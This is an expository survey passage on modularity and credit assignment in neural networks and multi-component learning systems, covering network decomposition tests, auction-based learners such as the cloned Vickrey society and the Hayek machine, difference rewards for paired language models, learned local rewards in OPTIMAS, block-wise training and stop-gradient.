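Average accuracy can hide changes in behaviour, especially for inputs that the original network found hard to classify. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a stricter test. They extract one component for each class, let the components jointly choose a class, and compare the choice $\hat{y}^{\downarrow}$ with the original network's choice $\hat{y}$. If $S_i$ is the set of units that component $i$ uses and $S$ is the full set, the test requires

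$$\Pr\big[\hat{y}^{\downarrow}(x) \neq \hat{y}(x) \,\big|\, x \text{ near a decision boundary}\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le \gamma \ \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad \frac{|S_i|}{|S|} \le 1-\eta.$$

The components must rarely change a close decision, must not overlap too much, and must each be smaller than the original network. The researchers allowed up to 10 per cent disagreement and an overlap of at most 0.5, and required each component to drop at least 30 per cent of the units. They counted a decision as close if the gap between the original network's top two scores was among the smallest fifth.

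A small BERT language model passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2 per cent disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.363. The same kind of model failed on news articles with four topics, with 21 per cent disagreement. Two image classifiers also failed under every setting the researchers tried. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can largely be decomposed and vision models often can't, but the claim about language models is based on one success in two tasks.

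Without the low-overlap requirement, one standard pruning method would have looked successful. It disagreed with the original on only 1 per cent of close decisions, but the overlap was 0.994, so it had kept almost the same subnetwork for every class.

Even the successful components were far from independent. If two components each keep half the units, an overlap of 0.363 means they share about 53 per cent of their units, compared with 50 per cent for two halves chosen at random. Changing a shared unit to improve one category could therefore affect the other.

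### What an extracted component can lose at the next update

Unlike separate training, extraction lets developers train the whole network for its final goal without deciding on the components in advance. They can also apply it to an existing network. But a mask describes the network at one moment, so at best it establishes static modularity.

Suppose the two-number network has a second output that shares the first number. With $a=2$, $b_1=3$ and $b_2=4$, the outputs are $b_1ax=6x$ and $b_2ax=8x$. A mask for the first output keeps $a$ and $b_1$, and a mask for the second keeps $a$ and $b_2$. Each extracted component computes its output exactly. If the first target then changes to $8x$ and a developer trains on that output alone, $a$ rises to about 2.43 and $b_1$ to about 3.30, as before. The second output becomes about $9.7x$, although its target is still $8x$ and training did not change $b_2$.

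Shi and colleagues' results suggest that larger networks have the same difficulty. When they counted the errors on one task five times as heavily, the accuracy on the other tasks and the number of weights in those tasks' components also changed. Emphasising $a^2$ improved that task and made the others worse on average, while emphasising $ab$ improved all five. These were new training runs, not updates to a finished network, but they show that the training signal for one task affects the components for the others. The researchers recomputed the masks at every checkpoint when they tracked specialisation during training, so the rising scores do not show that an old mask would still pick out the right weights later.

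A developer could protect the second output by freezing $a$, since $b_1$ can reach 4 by itself. This works only if the unshared weights can make the whole correction, and in Shi and colleagues' networks much of the early computation was shared. Gradient routing instead controls which weights each kind of data may change during training.

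## Which learning rules can change one component without changing the others?

A mask shows which weights are used for a task now, but the next update may change those weights for reasons unrelated to the task. Chang and colleagues therefore look for learning rules that can correct one decision without disturbing the others. Each component in their agent scores only one possible action, such as turning left, and the agent chooses an action by comparing the scores.

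### Three decisions and one failed delivery

Suppose the warehouse robot makes three decisions to deliver a parcel: which shelf to visit, which aisle to take and which loading bay to use. It receives a reward of 1 at the end. Without discounting, after long training it values all three decisions at 1, because each has always led to that reward. Then the usual bay closes, and the next delivery earns a reward of 0. The shelf and the aisle were still the right choices, since another bay is open at the end of the same aisle.

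A single-step temporal-difference method corrects the value of a decision using only the reward that follows immediately and the best value available in the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \max_j Q(s_{t+1}, j) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the error at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the robot's value for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The error is $0+1-1=0$ for both the shelf and the aisle. The bay has no next state, so its error is $0-1=-1$, and only its value changes.

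Other methods compare each value with the return, the total reward that followed. The total was 0, so all three errors are $-1$, and training lowers the values of two good decisions along with the bad one. Similarly, a reward for a language model's final answer can change the reasoning that came before it.

The single-step method fully protects the earlier decisions for only one update. Suppose each update moves a value halfway to its target, so the closed bay is now worth 0.5. If the robot repeats the delivery before it has found a better bay, the errors are 0, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the value of the aisle falls to 0.75. On the third attempt the error for the shelf is $-0.25$, so the closure now affects the first decision too. But if the robot has meanwhile learned that the open bay is worth 1, the best value at the end of the aisle is 1 again, and the aisle's value starts to recover. How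 far the values of the earlier decisions fall depends on how soon the robot finds the open bay.

### What it means for two corrections to be independent

Statistical independence usually applies to quantities that vary over repeated trials, but a trained component is one particular list of numbers. Chang and colleagues therefore use algorithmic independence, which compares description lengths. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Two files are algorithmically independent if having one does not make it possible to write a shorter program for the other.

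For example, two files of a million random digits each are independent. If the second file is instead a copy of the first with every digit raised by one, a very short program turns one into the other, and describing both takes hardly more space than describing one. The overlap between two files is

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y).$$

In these terms, an agent has static modularity if no two of its components overlap. It has dynamic modularity if the updated components have no overlap beyond what follows from the old components and the execution trace, a record of the states, scores, actions and rewards in the latest attempt. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the trace, $\mathbf{f}$ for the old components and $\delta_t$ for the correction, or gradient, that the learning rule produces for the decision at step $t$. The modularity constraint is

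$$I(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T \mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{f}) \;\overset{+}{=}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} K(\delta_t \mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{f}) - K(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T \mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{f}) \;\overset{+}{=}\; 0.$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the plus sign over the equals sign means "up to a constant that does not grow with the length of the files". So, given the trace and the old components, describing all the corrections together must take as much space as describing them one by one.

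Chang and colleagues prove that dynamic modularity holds at every update if and only if the learning rule meets this constraint and the components were independent at the start. Components with separate random starting values meet the second condition, but two copies of one pretrained network do not, even if their parameters are kept separate afterward.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can test the constraint directly. The researchers replace the constraint with a check that a person can do on paper.

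### Checking a diagram of the learning algorithm

To start the check, a programmer draws a diagram of the whole learning algorithm, with a node for every quantity the algorithm uses or calculates and an arrow from each quantity to the ones it helps calculate. Such diagrams usually show components as operations that turn one quantity into another, but here the components must also be quantities, because learning changes them. Chang and colleagues therefore treat "apply component $f$ to input $x$" as an operation with two inputs, $f$ and $x$, so that a single diagram can show both how the agent acts and how it learns.

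The next step is to look for d-separation, a property of such diagrams that comes from research on causality. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to find which quantities in an agent's environment are independent once others are known. The rule concerns paths between two nodes, and what happens at each node along the way. Three patterns are possible:

- **Chain:** loose camera mount → wrong distance → collision. To someone who already knows how wrong the distance was, news about the mount adds nothing about the collision. Knowing the middle node blocks the path.
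- **Fork:** wrong distance to shelves ← loose camera mount → wrong distance to people. The two errors tend to occur together, but to someone who knows the state of the mount, one error gives no further information about the other. Again, knowing the middle node blocks the path.
- **Collider:** flat tyre → late parcel ← blocked aisle. This pattern works the other way round. A flat tyre normally gives no information about the aisle, but if the parcel was late and the tyres are fine, a blocked aisle becomes more likely. Knowing the middle node, or something it leads to, opens the path.

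Two nodes are d-separated if the known nodes leave every path between them blocked.

For a learning rule, the known nodes are the trace and the old components, and the nodes to separate are the corrections. The pattern to look for is a fork whose middle node is a quantity that the rule calculates along the way:

$$\delta_1 \;\leftarrow\; \text{shared intermediate quantity} \;\rightarrow\; \delta_2$$

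The intermediate quantity is not one of the known nodes, so the path is open and the rule fails. If each intermediate quantity feeds only one correction, the rule passes.

The two-number network fails this check because backpropagation calculates the output error $(ba-6)x$ once and uses it in both gradients. Any chain of components that learns from one final loss fails for the same reason.

### Which methods pass

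**Policy-gradient methods**, which include PPO and its variant with separate networks, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They fail because of the softmax, the usual formula for turning the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities, which has a shared denominator:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Under the basic policy-gradient rule, one action's score affects the corrections for all of them. Suppose the robot chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It tries the first, and the result is one point worse than expected. The rule changes the three scores in proportion to $-0.5$, $+0.3$ and $+0.2$, although the robot learned nothing new about the second and third actions. If the third action had started with a higher score, so that the probabilities were 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, the changes would be in proportion to $-0.6$, $+0.24$ and $+0.36$.

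**Multi-step return methods** fail because several steps use the same sum of rewards, as in the delivery with errors of $-1$, $-1$ and $-1$. PPO normally has this problem too, since it estimates how good an action was from the combined results of many later steps.

**Single-step temporal-difference methods** can change one component without changing the others if no two steps lead to the same state. The intermediate quantity is the best value in the next state, and the methods use it only in the correction for the action just taken. The other actions get no correction. If two steps lead to the same state, this separation fails because both corrections use that state's value.

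Chang and colleagues treat repeated states as special cases and leave them out of their analysis. But repeated states are common for a robot, which repeats a state whenever it bumps into a shelf and stays where it is. States could also repeat in the paper's own experiments, because a wrong action left the agent in the same room. The best route never repeated a state, but an agent that was still learning could do so often.

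Independent corrections are also not enough if two actions share parameters, because correcting one action's value then changes the other's. DQN, a widely used method, makes single-step corrections but uses one network to output the values of all actions. The older methods Q-learning and SARSA avoid this problem when they store each value in its own table cell.

| Method | Separate parameters for each action | Independent corrections |
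|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No |
| PPO with a separate network for each action | Yes | No |
| DQN | No | Yes, if no state recurs |
| Q-learning or SARSA with a table | Yes | Yes, if no state recurs |
| Cloned Vickrey society (CVS) | Yes | Yes, if no state recurs |

When they wrote the paper, Chang and colleagues knew of no method other than CVS that met both conditions with neural networks. They add that other single-step methods could easily meet them if each action had its own network.

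The formal constraint and the diagram do not fully match. The trace contains every action's score, so a short program could calculate the softmax denominator from it, and the denominator should not count as extra overlap. If every internal step of a learning rule is a short, fixed program, the constraint holds for PPO as well, because a short program can reproduce each correction from the trace and the old components. The main text rules this out by assuming that the internal steps are not short programs, but the appendix assumes that they are. The diagram is still a good way to find quantities that link several corrections, and the delivery example shows why those links matter, but the proof that the diagram measures algorithmic independence is less secure.

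### An auction between actions

CVS comes from an earlier paper by Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. Each action has a bidder, a small network that takes in the current state and offers a price for the right to act. The agent takes the action of the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. This is the rule of a Vickrey auction. In return the winner collects any reward from the environment, plus the winning bid in the next auction. Its utility, or net gain, is

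$$U_t^i = \underbrace{r_t + \gamma \max_k b_{t+1}^k}_{\text{income}} - \underbrace{\max_{j\neq i} b_t^j}_{\text{price}},$$

where $b_t^j$ is the bid of bidder $j$ at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The losers' utility is zero. Training adjusts each bidder to increase its own utility, and no bidder ever trains on the return of the whole agent.

The second-price rule makes honest bidding the best strategy. One of the paper's tests had a single step and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If every bidder offers what its action is worth, the fourth bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid of 0.6 and gains 0.2. Bidding higher would not change the price, and bidding below 0.6 would lose the auction. The third bidder could win by offering 0.9, but it would pay 0.8 for a reward of 0.6 and lose 0.2. When all bids are honest, the best action gets the highest bid.

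When a second-price auction is repeated over several steps, the current winner pays the second-highest bid, but the previous winner receives the highest one. A bidder that expects to win can therefore bid far too much without paying more, which makes the previous action look better than it is. The paper's term for this is "market bubble".

It can also let the bidder with the less valuable action win. Suppose the first bidder's action is worth 1 and the second's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids nothing. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

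To prevent this, CVS gives every action two bidders, called clones. In the experiments the clones shared one network, so when one clone's bid was inflated, the other's usually was too, and the winner had to pay the other clone's bid. In the four-action test, both clones of the best action would bid 0.8, and the winner would pay 0.8 and gain nothing.

Because the winner now pays what it bid, its utility has the same form as the single-step error. In the delivery example, suppose the clones for the aisle bid 1 and the best bid for a loading bay has fallen to 0.5. The winner's utility is then $0+0.5-1=-0.5$, the same as the aisle's error on the second attempt.

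Chang, Kaushik and colleagues prove that if every bidder offers the true long-term value of its action, no bidder can gain by changing its bid alone, and the agent as a whole acts optimally. To their knowledge, earlier market-based learners had no such proof. The proof does not guarantee that training will find these bids, so they also tested whether it does. In one task, an agent had to move along a line of states to a reward at the far end. Without clones of the bidders, the agent failed to find the best policy. The version that learned fastest had clones and gave each winner exactly what the next winner paid.

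The bidders learned with PPO, even though PPO fails the criterion. PPO adjusted the probabilities of each bidder's possible bids rather than the probabilities of different actions, so the bidders did not share a softmax.

Another experiment used auctions to choose between whole skills. An agent had three pretrained skills: opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. It first received a reward for reaching the green goal, and later only for reaching the blue one. CVS adapted faster than a PPO agent that chose among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed, and those that did changed less. The results are averages of only three runs, and Chang and colleagues call the comparison of weights suggestive. The skills stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment tested only changes in when the agent uses each skill.

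### Nine tests with one changed decision

The 2021 paper tested the theory in a simulated series of rooms. Each room contained the key to one of six doors, and the agent had to choose that door to move on. Any other choice left it where it was, and it received a reward only for opening the last door.

The researchers used three arrangements of decisions: three decisions in a row, one first decision that led to either of two second decisions, and two possible first decisions that led to the same second decision. After the agents had trained for ten million steps, the researchers changed a single correct decision and let them continue. Three such changes for each arrangement gave nine transfer tasks, each with ten random seeds.

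CVS, PPO and the PPO variant with separate networks learned the original tasks at similar speeds. In all nine transfer tasks, CVS needed the least experience. The difference was largest when the last of three decisions changed. In that case, PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as CVS, and the variant needed 6.1 times as much. This pattern fits the theory, because a mistake at the end of a sequence follows more correct decisions that a shared signal could disturb.

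CVS also affected the correct decisions. In a talk about the paper, Chang and colleagues show that the bids for the first two actions changed after the switch, though they recovered much faster than the scores in the PPO variant. The same happens in the delivery example, where a bad result affects the earlier decisions on later attempts.

CVS needs about twice as much computing time as PPO and its variant for the same amount of experience. Ten million steps took CVS about six hours on average, while the other two took three. On those figures, CVS would be about seven times as fast as PPO in computing time in the most favourable task, and about three times as fast as the variant.

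It is also hard to say which feature of CVS was responsible. Unlike the PPO variant, CVS has no softmax across actions and no shared sum of rewards, but it also has an auction and a different way of trying new actions. The paper did not test SARSA with a separate network for each action, which would have been a closer comparison because it also makes single-step corrections but has no auction.

In the forgetting test, the PPO variant matched CVS when it returned to its first task. However, it had learned the second task about as slowly as ordinary PPO, and CVS had learned it faster than both. Separate parameters therefore seem to have been enough to preserve the old skill, while independent corrections helped the agent learn the new one. An engineer who only wants to protect existing behaviour might not need an auction.

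### Applying the criterion to larger agents

The agents in these tests used tiny networks, each with two hidden layers of 20 units. Their input was a short list of zeros and ones that encoded the room and the key. A warehouse robot works from camera images, and its actions would normally share one vision network, which would break the requirement for separate parameters. Giving each of 50 actions its own vision network would meet the requirement, but the robot would have to learn to recognise shelves 50 times. Freezing a pretrained vision network would take less training, but the same training could not improve that network.

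The criterion also gives only a yes or a no. Suppose the robot tries one action while another has a probability of 0.001. If the result is one point worse than expected, the basic policy-gradient rule raises the other action's score by only 0.001. An engineer might be willing to ignore that change, but the criterion treats it the same as a change of 0.3. Chang and colleagues say that future work should measure how strongly corrections depend on one another.

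The underlying theory has a related limitation: it ignores constants, so its statements are about descriptions that grow without limit and, strictly speaking, do not apply to a network of fixed size. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a theory that covers such networks. For now, the small experiments above are the main evidence that the criterion predicts anything about real networks.

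Little work appears to have followed the 2021 paper. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey, says that researchers have paid very little attention to the modularity of reinforcement learning at a fundamental level, and names that paper as perhaps the one exception. Chang's doctoral thesis, *Neural Software Abstractions* (2023), includes a chapter on local credit assignment whose headings match the paper's. His list of doctoral papers, *Ph.D. Research*, contains no later paper on the subject.

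Another, more recent concern is whether a separate signal for a component teaches it anything useful. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026) study trading systems made of several learned components in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, and warn that a signal can reduce a component's own loss without giving it new information relevant to the decision or improving the financial result. In the warehouse, a perception component could get better at measuring the distance to the ceiling without helping the robot deliver more parcels.

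## Can each component be given its own training signal?

A separate training signal is useful only if improving a component's score on it also improves the whole agent. A warehouse robot's reward for delivering a parcel, for example, depends on every component. A designer can derive a local reward from it, which is a signal for one component alone, or give the component its own loss and stop all other losses from changing it.

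### Components that pay one another

John Holland's classifier systems, which he described in the 1980s, consist of many simple rules that post messages and react to them. The rules bid for the right to act. In Holland's bucket brigade, a winning rule passes its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and the rules that are active when a reward arrives receive the reward. Suppose rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C receives a reward. At first only C gains. Next time C can bid more, so B gains, and the time after that A does. The reward moves back along the chain one rule at a time.

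Splitting the final reward equally among active rules can reward a rule for making the system worse. Suppose three rules are active when a reward of 9 arrives, so each receives 3. If a fourth rule also becomes active and does nothing but reduce the reward to 8, each rule receives 2, so the fourth rule gains 2. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, compare this to the overuse of a common pasture and think it helps explain why classifier systems never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems.

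*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposed the Hayek machine, a collection of small programs that each have their own money. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, the programs bid in an auction for ownership of the whole world, and only the owner may act on it. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. A program can't bid more than it has.

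For example, suppose a delivery is worth 10. The program that chooses the shelf buys the world for 5, the one that chooses the aisle pays 6 and the one that chooses the loading bay pays 9. Their profits are $6-5=1$, $9-6=3$ and $10-9=1$. The intermediate payments cancel, so the profits add up to the reward minus the first price. If a new aisle program wins with a bid of 7 but leaves the robot in a dead end, where no program bids more than 2, it loses 5. A program that buys the world for 9.5 and does nothing loses 0.5, because the bay program still bids only 9.

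Baum and Durdanovic argue that a new program can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns, provided that programs make only profitable trades and three property rules hold. The rules are that everything belongs to some program, no program has to sell, and whatever one program pays, another receives. An owner that wants to keep the world can outbid the others at no cost, because it pays itself.

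New programs enter as random mutations of rich ones. The parent supplies starting money and takes a share of the profits, and the system deletes any program whose money falls below the starting sum. A small tax on computing time penalizes slow programs.

In the main test, the Hayek machine had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. It received a reward only when it declared a correct copy finished. It learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. A neural network that learned value estimates could handle only eight blocks, and it needed a hand-written feature that counted the correct blocks. The Hayek machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

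Baum and Durdanovic then tested versions of the system that broke their property rules. When they chose the auction winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. When they let programs create money, the programs evolved to exploit this instead of solving puzzles. When money drained away too fast, the surviving programs were essentially random. These experiments are more direct evidence for the property rules than the comparison with a neural network, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

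New programs could still harm the system despite the market. An earlier paper, Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, describes a price mechanism that lets a new program enter only if its expected gain exceeds that of its direct competitors. In the later experiments, however, new programs often made the system fail, and a bad one could ruin many attempts before it ran out of money. The system reached its full performance only while the researchers suspended the creation of new programs.

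A program's income also depends on the next program's bid. If the bay program gets worse and bids only 4, the aisle program loses 2 on each delivery, although it has not changed. The same is true of programs in the cloned Vickrey society from the previous section.

### Rewarding the difference a component makes

A more direct approach is to remove a component and see how much the result falls. If $R$ is the result with every component and $R_{-i}$ is the result without component $i$, the difference reward is

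$$D_i = R - R_{-i}.$$

Suppose an agent has three components, A, B and C. It needs both A and B to succeed, and C does nothing. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. Removing A or B lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has a difference reward of 1. Removing C doesn't change the score, so its difference reward is 0.

| Component | Shared reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
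| A | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| B | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The difference rewards correctly show that C is idle, but they add up to 2 when the result is only 1. If A and B can each do the whole job alone, the rewards add up to too little instead. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get 0, and an engineer who concluded that neither is needed would break the agent by removing both.

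The last column of the table divides the result among the components using Shapley values, which always add up to the total. A component's Shapley value is the average amount the result rises when that component is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time. A raises the result only if B is already there, which happens in half the orders. The drawback is the number of combinations to test, which rises from eight for three components to more than a million for twenty.

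The wrong total does little harm in training. $R_{-i}$ is the result without component $i$, so it doesn't depend on how that component behaves. If the other components stay fixed, a change in component $i$ that raises its difference reward $D_i$ by 0.1 therefore also raises the whole agent's result $R$ by 0.1.

A component's difference reward still depends on the other components. If B breaks, the agent fails with or without A, and A's difference reward falls from 1 to 0 even if A works perfectly. An engineer also has to decide what removing a component means. Switching off the robot's planner might stop the robot, while replacing the planner with a rule that always heads for the nearest bay would give a very different $R_{-i}$.

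### Credit for language models that train together

Li, Tian and colleagues apply the difference reward to pairs of language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, have one model, the Thinker, write out its reasoning about a mathematics problem. A second model, the Solver, reads this and gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's contribution, they also have the Solver answer without the Thinker's text and subtract the second result from the first. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there are four cases:

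| Both models | Solver alone | Shared reward for the Thinker | Difference reward for the Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A Thinker with a shared reward gets full credit for problems that the Solver could have solved alone. The difference reward gives no credit for these problems and penalises text that misleads the Solver. The method rescales these rewards before training. The Solver can't have a matching difference reward because there is no final answer without the Solver, so its training signal combines the joint result with the result it gets alone.

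Li and colleagues show that, on average, the difference reward pushes the Thinker in the same direction as the shared reward. It may also be less noisy. When the Solver can solve an easy problem alone, a shared reward reinforces whatever the Thinker wrote, and it takes many examples for these accidental pushes to cancel out. The proof requires that the Solver's separate attempt not depend on what the Thinker wrote, and the noise falls only if that attempt predicts well enough how the pair would do.

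The results were mixed. The researchers first trained four pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set, the difference reward beat the shared reward in all four pairs, by between 1 and 2.2 percentage points. Across all five test sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. The largest differences, in both directions, came from a competition test with only 40 questions, where 12.5 points is five answers. With a related method called GSPO, the difference reward did better in four of ten comparisons, worse in three and the same in three. Each result comes from a single training run, and the difference reward needed extra computation for the Solver's separate attempts.

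The gains may be small because GRPO already compares each answer with the average for the same question, which removes some of the same noise. They may also be small because the Thinker added little. When Li and colleagues removed it from three trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points.

They also tried having the two models rate their own and each other's contributions. The reward still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct, but the ratings adjust it slightly, so the model with the higher rating gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one. Li and colleagues warn that such ratings can be noisy or exploited. *LangMARL* (2026) instead uses a separate critic, a language model that has access to everything the agents did during an attempt and writes feedback for each one. Each agent then uses the feedback it receives to revise its instructions.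 This gives every agent a separate signal in words, but all the signals depend on one critic's account of what went wrong.

### Learning a local reward from the final result

Difference rewards and similar measures require many runs of the whole system. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by training a model to predict how much each component's output helps the final result. The method is for systems that combine several language models with tools such as search engines. Gradients can't pass through these systems, because the components exchange text and some have no trainable parameters. One component might have a prompt to rewrite, another a network to train, and a third only a setting, such as how many documents to retrieve.

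Each component gets a local reward function $r_k$, which scores its output $y$ for a given input $x_k$. The scores have to satisfy what Wu and colleagues call local–global alignment. If the local reward ranks one output above another, the whole system must do at least as well on average with the higher-ranked one:

$$r_k(x_k,y^+) \ge r_k(x_k,y^-) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-]$$

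Here $R$ is the score of the final answer. The average is needed because later components can respond differently each time they receive the same text.

Suppose a system answers questions with a query writer, a search tool and an answer writer. To train the query writer's local reward, Optimas runs the system up to that component and collects two possible queries. It then runs the search tool and the answer writer several times with each query. If the first query leads to a correct answer in three of four runs and the second in one of four, the first becomes $y^+$ and the second $y^-$. The local reward function learns from many such pairs by reducing the ranking loss

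$$L_k = -\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k,y^+) - r_k(x_k,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 if both queries get the same score, 0.13 if the query that led to better answers scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The only label the loss uses is which query led to better answers, so nobody has to say what a good query looks like.

Optimas can then improve a component without running the later components each time. It keeps the prompt with the highest local reward, trains a language model on the local reward by reinforcement learning, or favours the settings that score well. But it accepts a change only if the whole system also improves on a small set of validation examples.

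The local rewards become outdated as the other components change. Suppose the first answer writer handles long documents badly, so the query writer's local reward favours queries that find short ones. If a better answer writer replaces the first, long documents may be more useful, and the old local reward now favours the wrong queries. A new query writer may also send later components inputs unlike any that their local rewards have scored. After each change, Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons and adjusts the local rewards, mixing in some older comparisons to keep the adjustment stable.

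### How well the learned rewards worked

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems: product recommendation, medical questions, biomedical search, general questions that require several documents, and programming. Optimas scored highest on all five. On biomedical search, it raised the score from 40.7 to 50.5, while the best competing method reached 41.4. On medical questions, it reached 69.1 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for the best competing method, which only chooses which language model to use for each component.

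The paper reports that Optimas achieves an average relative improvement of 11.92 per cent over the best rival. However, two of the five figures in that average compare Optimas with a method that was not the best rival in the results. Against the best rival, the gain falls from 14.3 to 10.7 per cent on recommendation and from 9.0 to 6.1 per cent on programming, which lowers the average to about 10.6 per cent. Optimas used about as many runs of the whole system as two leading prompt-optimisation methods.

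When Wu and colleagues compared pairs of outputs, the learned local reward was higher for the one that led to a better final result 78 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 65 per cent on medical questions to 91 per cent on programming. A general-purpose language model given 20 examples did no better than chance at judging the same outputs. In tests on two components, more accurate local rewards led to better results for the whole system.

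A local reward that predicts the final score does not necessarily train the component for its intended role. On the question-answering task, one local reward came to favour short outputs because the final score measured word overlap with a short reference answer. The component's optimised prompt then included an instruction to keep its output short. Wu and colleagues present this as a sign that the rewards are interpretable. It also shows that a quirk in the final score can pass into every local reward, where an auditor might mistake it for part of a component's role.

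Adjusting one component at a time can also miss better combinations. Suppose the query writer and the search tool both use English, and the system would do better if both used German. Changing only one would make the results worse, so Optimas would reject either change. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method reaches a point where no change to a single component helps, but not that it finds the best system overall.

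### Training a network in blocks

Optimas still measures every local reward against the final result. Block-wise training goes further by giving each block a local loss that does not depend on the parameters of later blocks. The designer trains the first block on its own loss, freezes it, and then trains the next block on the first block's output.

In *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020) used this approach for image classification. They trained the first block to produce outputs that were far apart for images from different classes, which makes the classes easier to separate later. To train it, they needed to know only whether two images belonged to different classes, not which classes those were. A ResNet-18 network trained as two blocks in this way reached 94.93 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with end-to-end training.

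The split was very uneven, however. When the second block had only ten labelled images to learn from, one per class, accuracy was still 94.88 per cent, so the first block had already learned almost everything the task required. Duan and Príncipe explain in their 2021 survey that the theoretical guarantee also covers an uneven split, where the second block is just the final linear layer and the first contains everything else. Separating a planner from a perception component would be much harder.

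Another kind of local loss attaches a small temporary classifier to each block. The block and its classifier learn to predict the correct label together, and the designer discards the classifier after training. The survey lists results for such methods on ImageNet:

| Network | How researchers divided it | Accuracy with local losses | Accuracy with end-to-end training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Blocks of three layers | 67.6% | 67.9% |
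| VGG-19 | Two blocks | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Two blocks | 74.5% | 74.4% |

These results show that large image classifiers can be trained without passing a gradient through the whole network. By 2021, other alternatives to end-to-end training had generally done worse. One of them trains an extra network to predict the gradient that a block would have received from later blocks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred image categories, this method reached 48.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.2 per cent for end-to-end training.

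Accuracy usually falls when researchers divide a network into many thin blocks. One explanation is that early blocks discard information that doesn't reduce their own loss but that later blocks need. In the warehouse, a first block that learns only to tell parcels from shelves might discard colour, so a later block could not read a coloured label. One remedy adds a second loss that requires the block to keep enough information to reconstruct its input. Another combines a temporary classifier with a loss that trains the block to represent images of the same class similarly. With single-layer blocks, this combination reached 79.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.3 per cent for end-to-end training.

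Image classification suits this approach because every block can be trained on the correct label. The blocks then all work on the same task rather than taking different roles. According to the survey, it is unclear how far the guarantees extend beyond classification. An agent that receives only a reward after two hundred decisions has no correct label for training its first block.

Training a later block can't change the earlier ones. But later blocks learn from the earlier blocks' output, so retraining an early block can make every later block wrong.

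### Stopping a gradient between two components

End-to-end training can produce the same one-way dependence with an operation called stop-gradient. *FineART* (2026), which applies it to a two-armed robot, defines it as an operation that leaves a number unchanged when the network runs but treats it as a constant when the network learns:

$$\operatorname{sg}(z) = z, \qquad \frac{\partial \operatorname{sg}(z)}{\partial z} = 0$$

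In the two-number network with two outputs, training the first output for a new target also changed the shared number $a$ and made the second output wrong. If the first output is instead $b_1\operatorname{sg}(ax)$, its gradient with respect to $a$ is zero, so $a$ stays at 2 and only $b_1$ changes.

But the first output's loss can no longer improve $a$. If $a$ starts at 0, the later component receives only zeros, and no value of $b_1$ can produce a correct output. The earlier component needs another training signal, such as a loss that moves $a$ towards 2 whatever $b_1$ is. The later component can then adapt to the earlier one.

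Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this arrangement in a system that combines a large pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, with a smaller new component, called the action expert. The backbone has learned from large amounts of web data to interpret images and text. It interprets instructions such as "put the spoon in the bin" well, but is too slow at generating detailed movements. One of the company's models, which produced movements as text-like tokens, needed about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. The action expert takes the backbone's internal numbers at every layer as input and produces continuous movements much faster.

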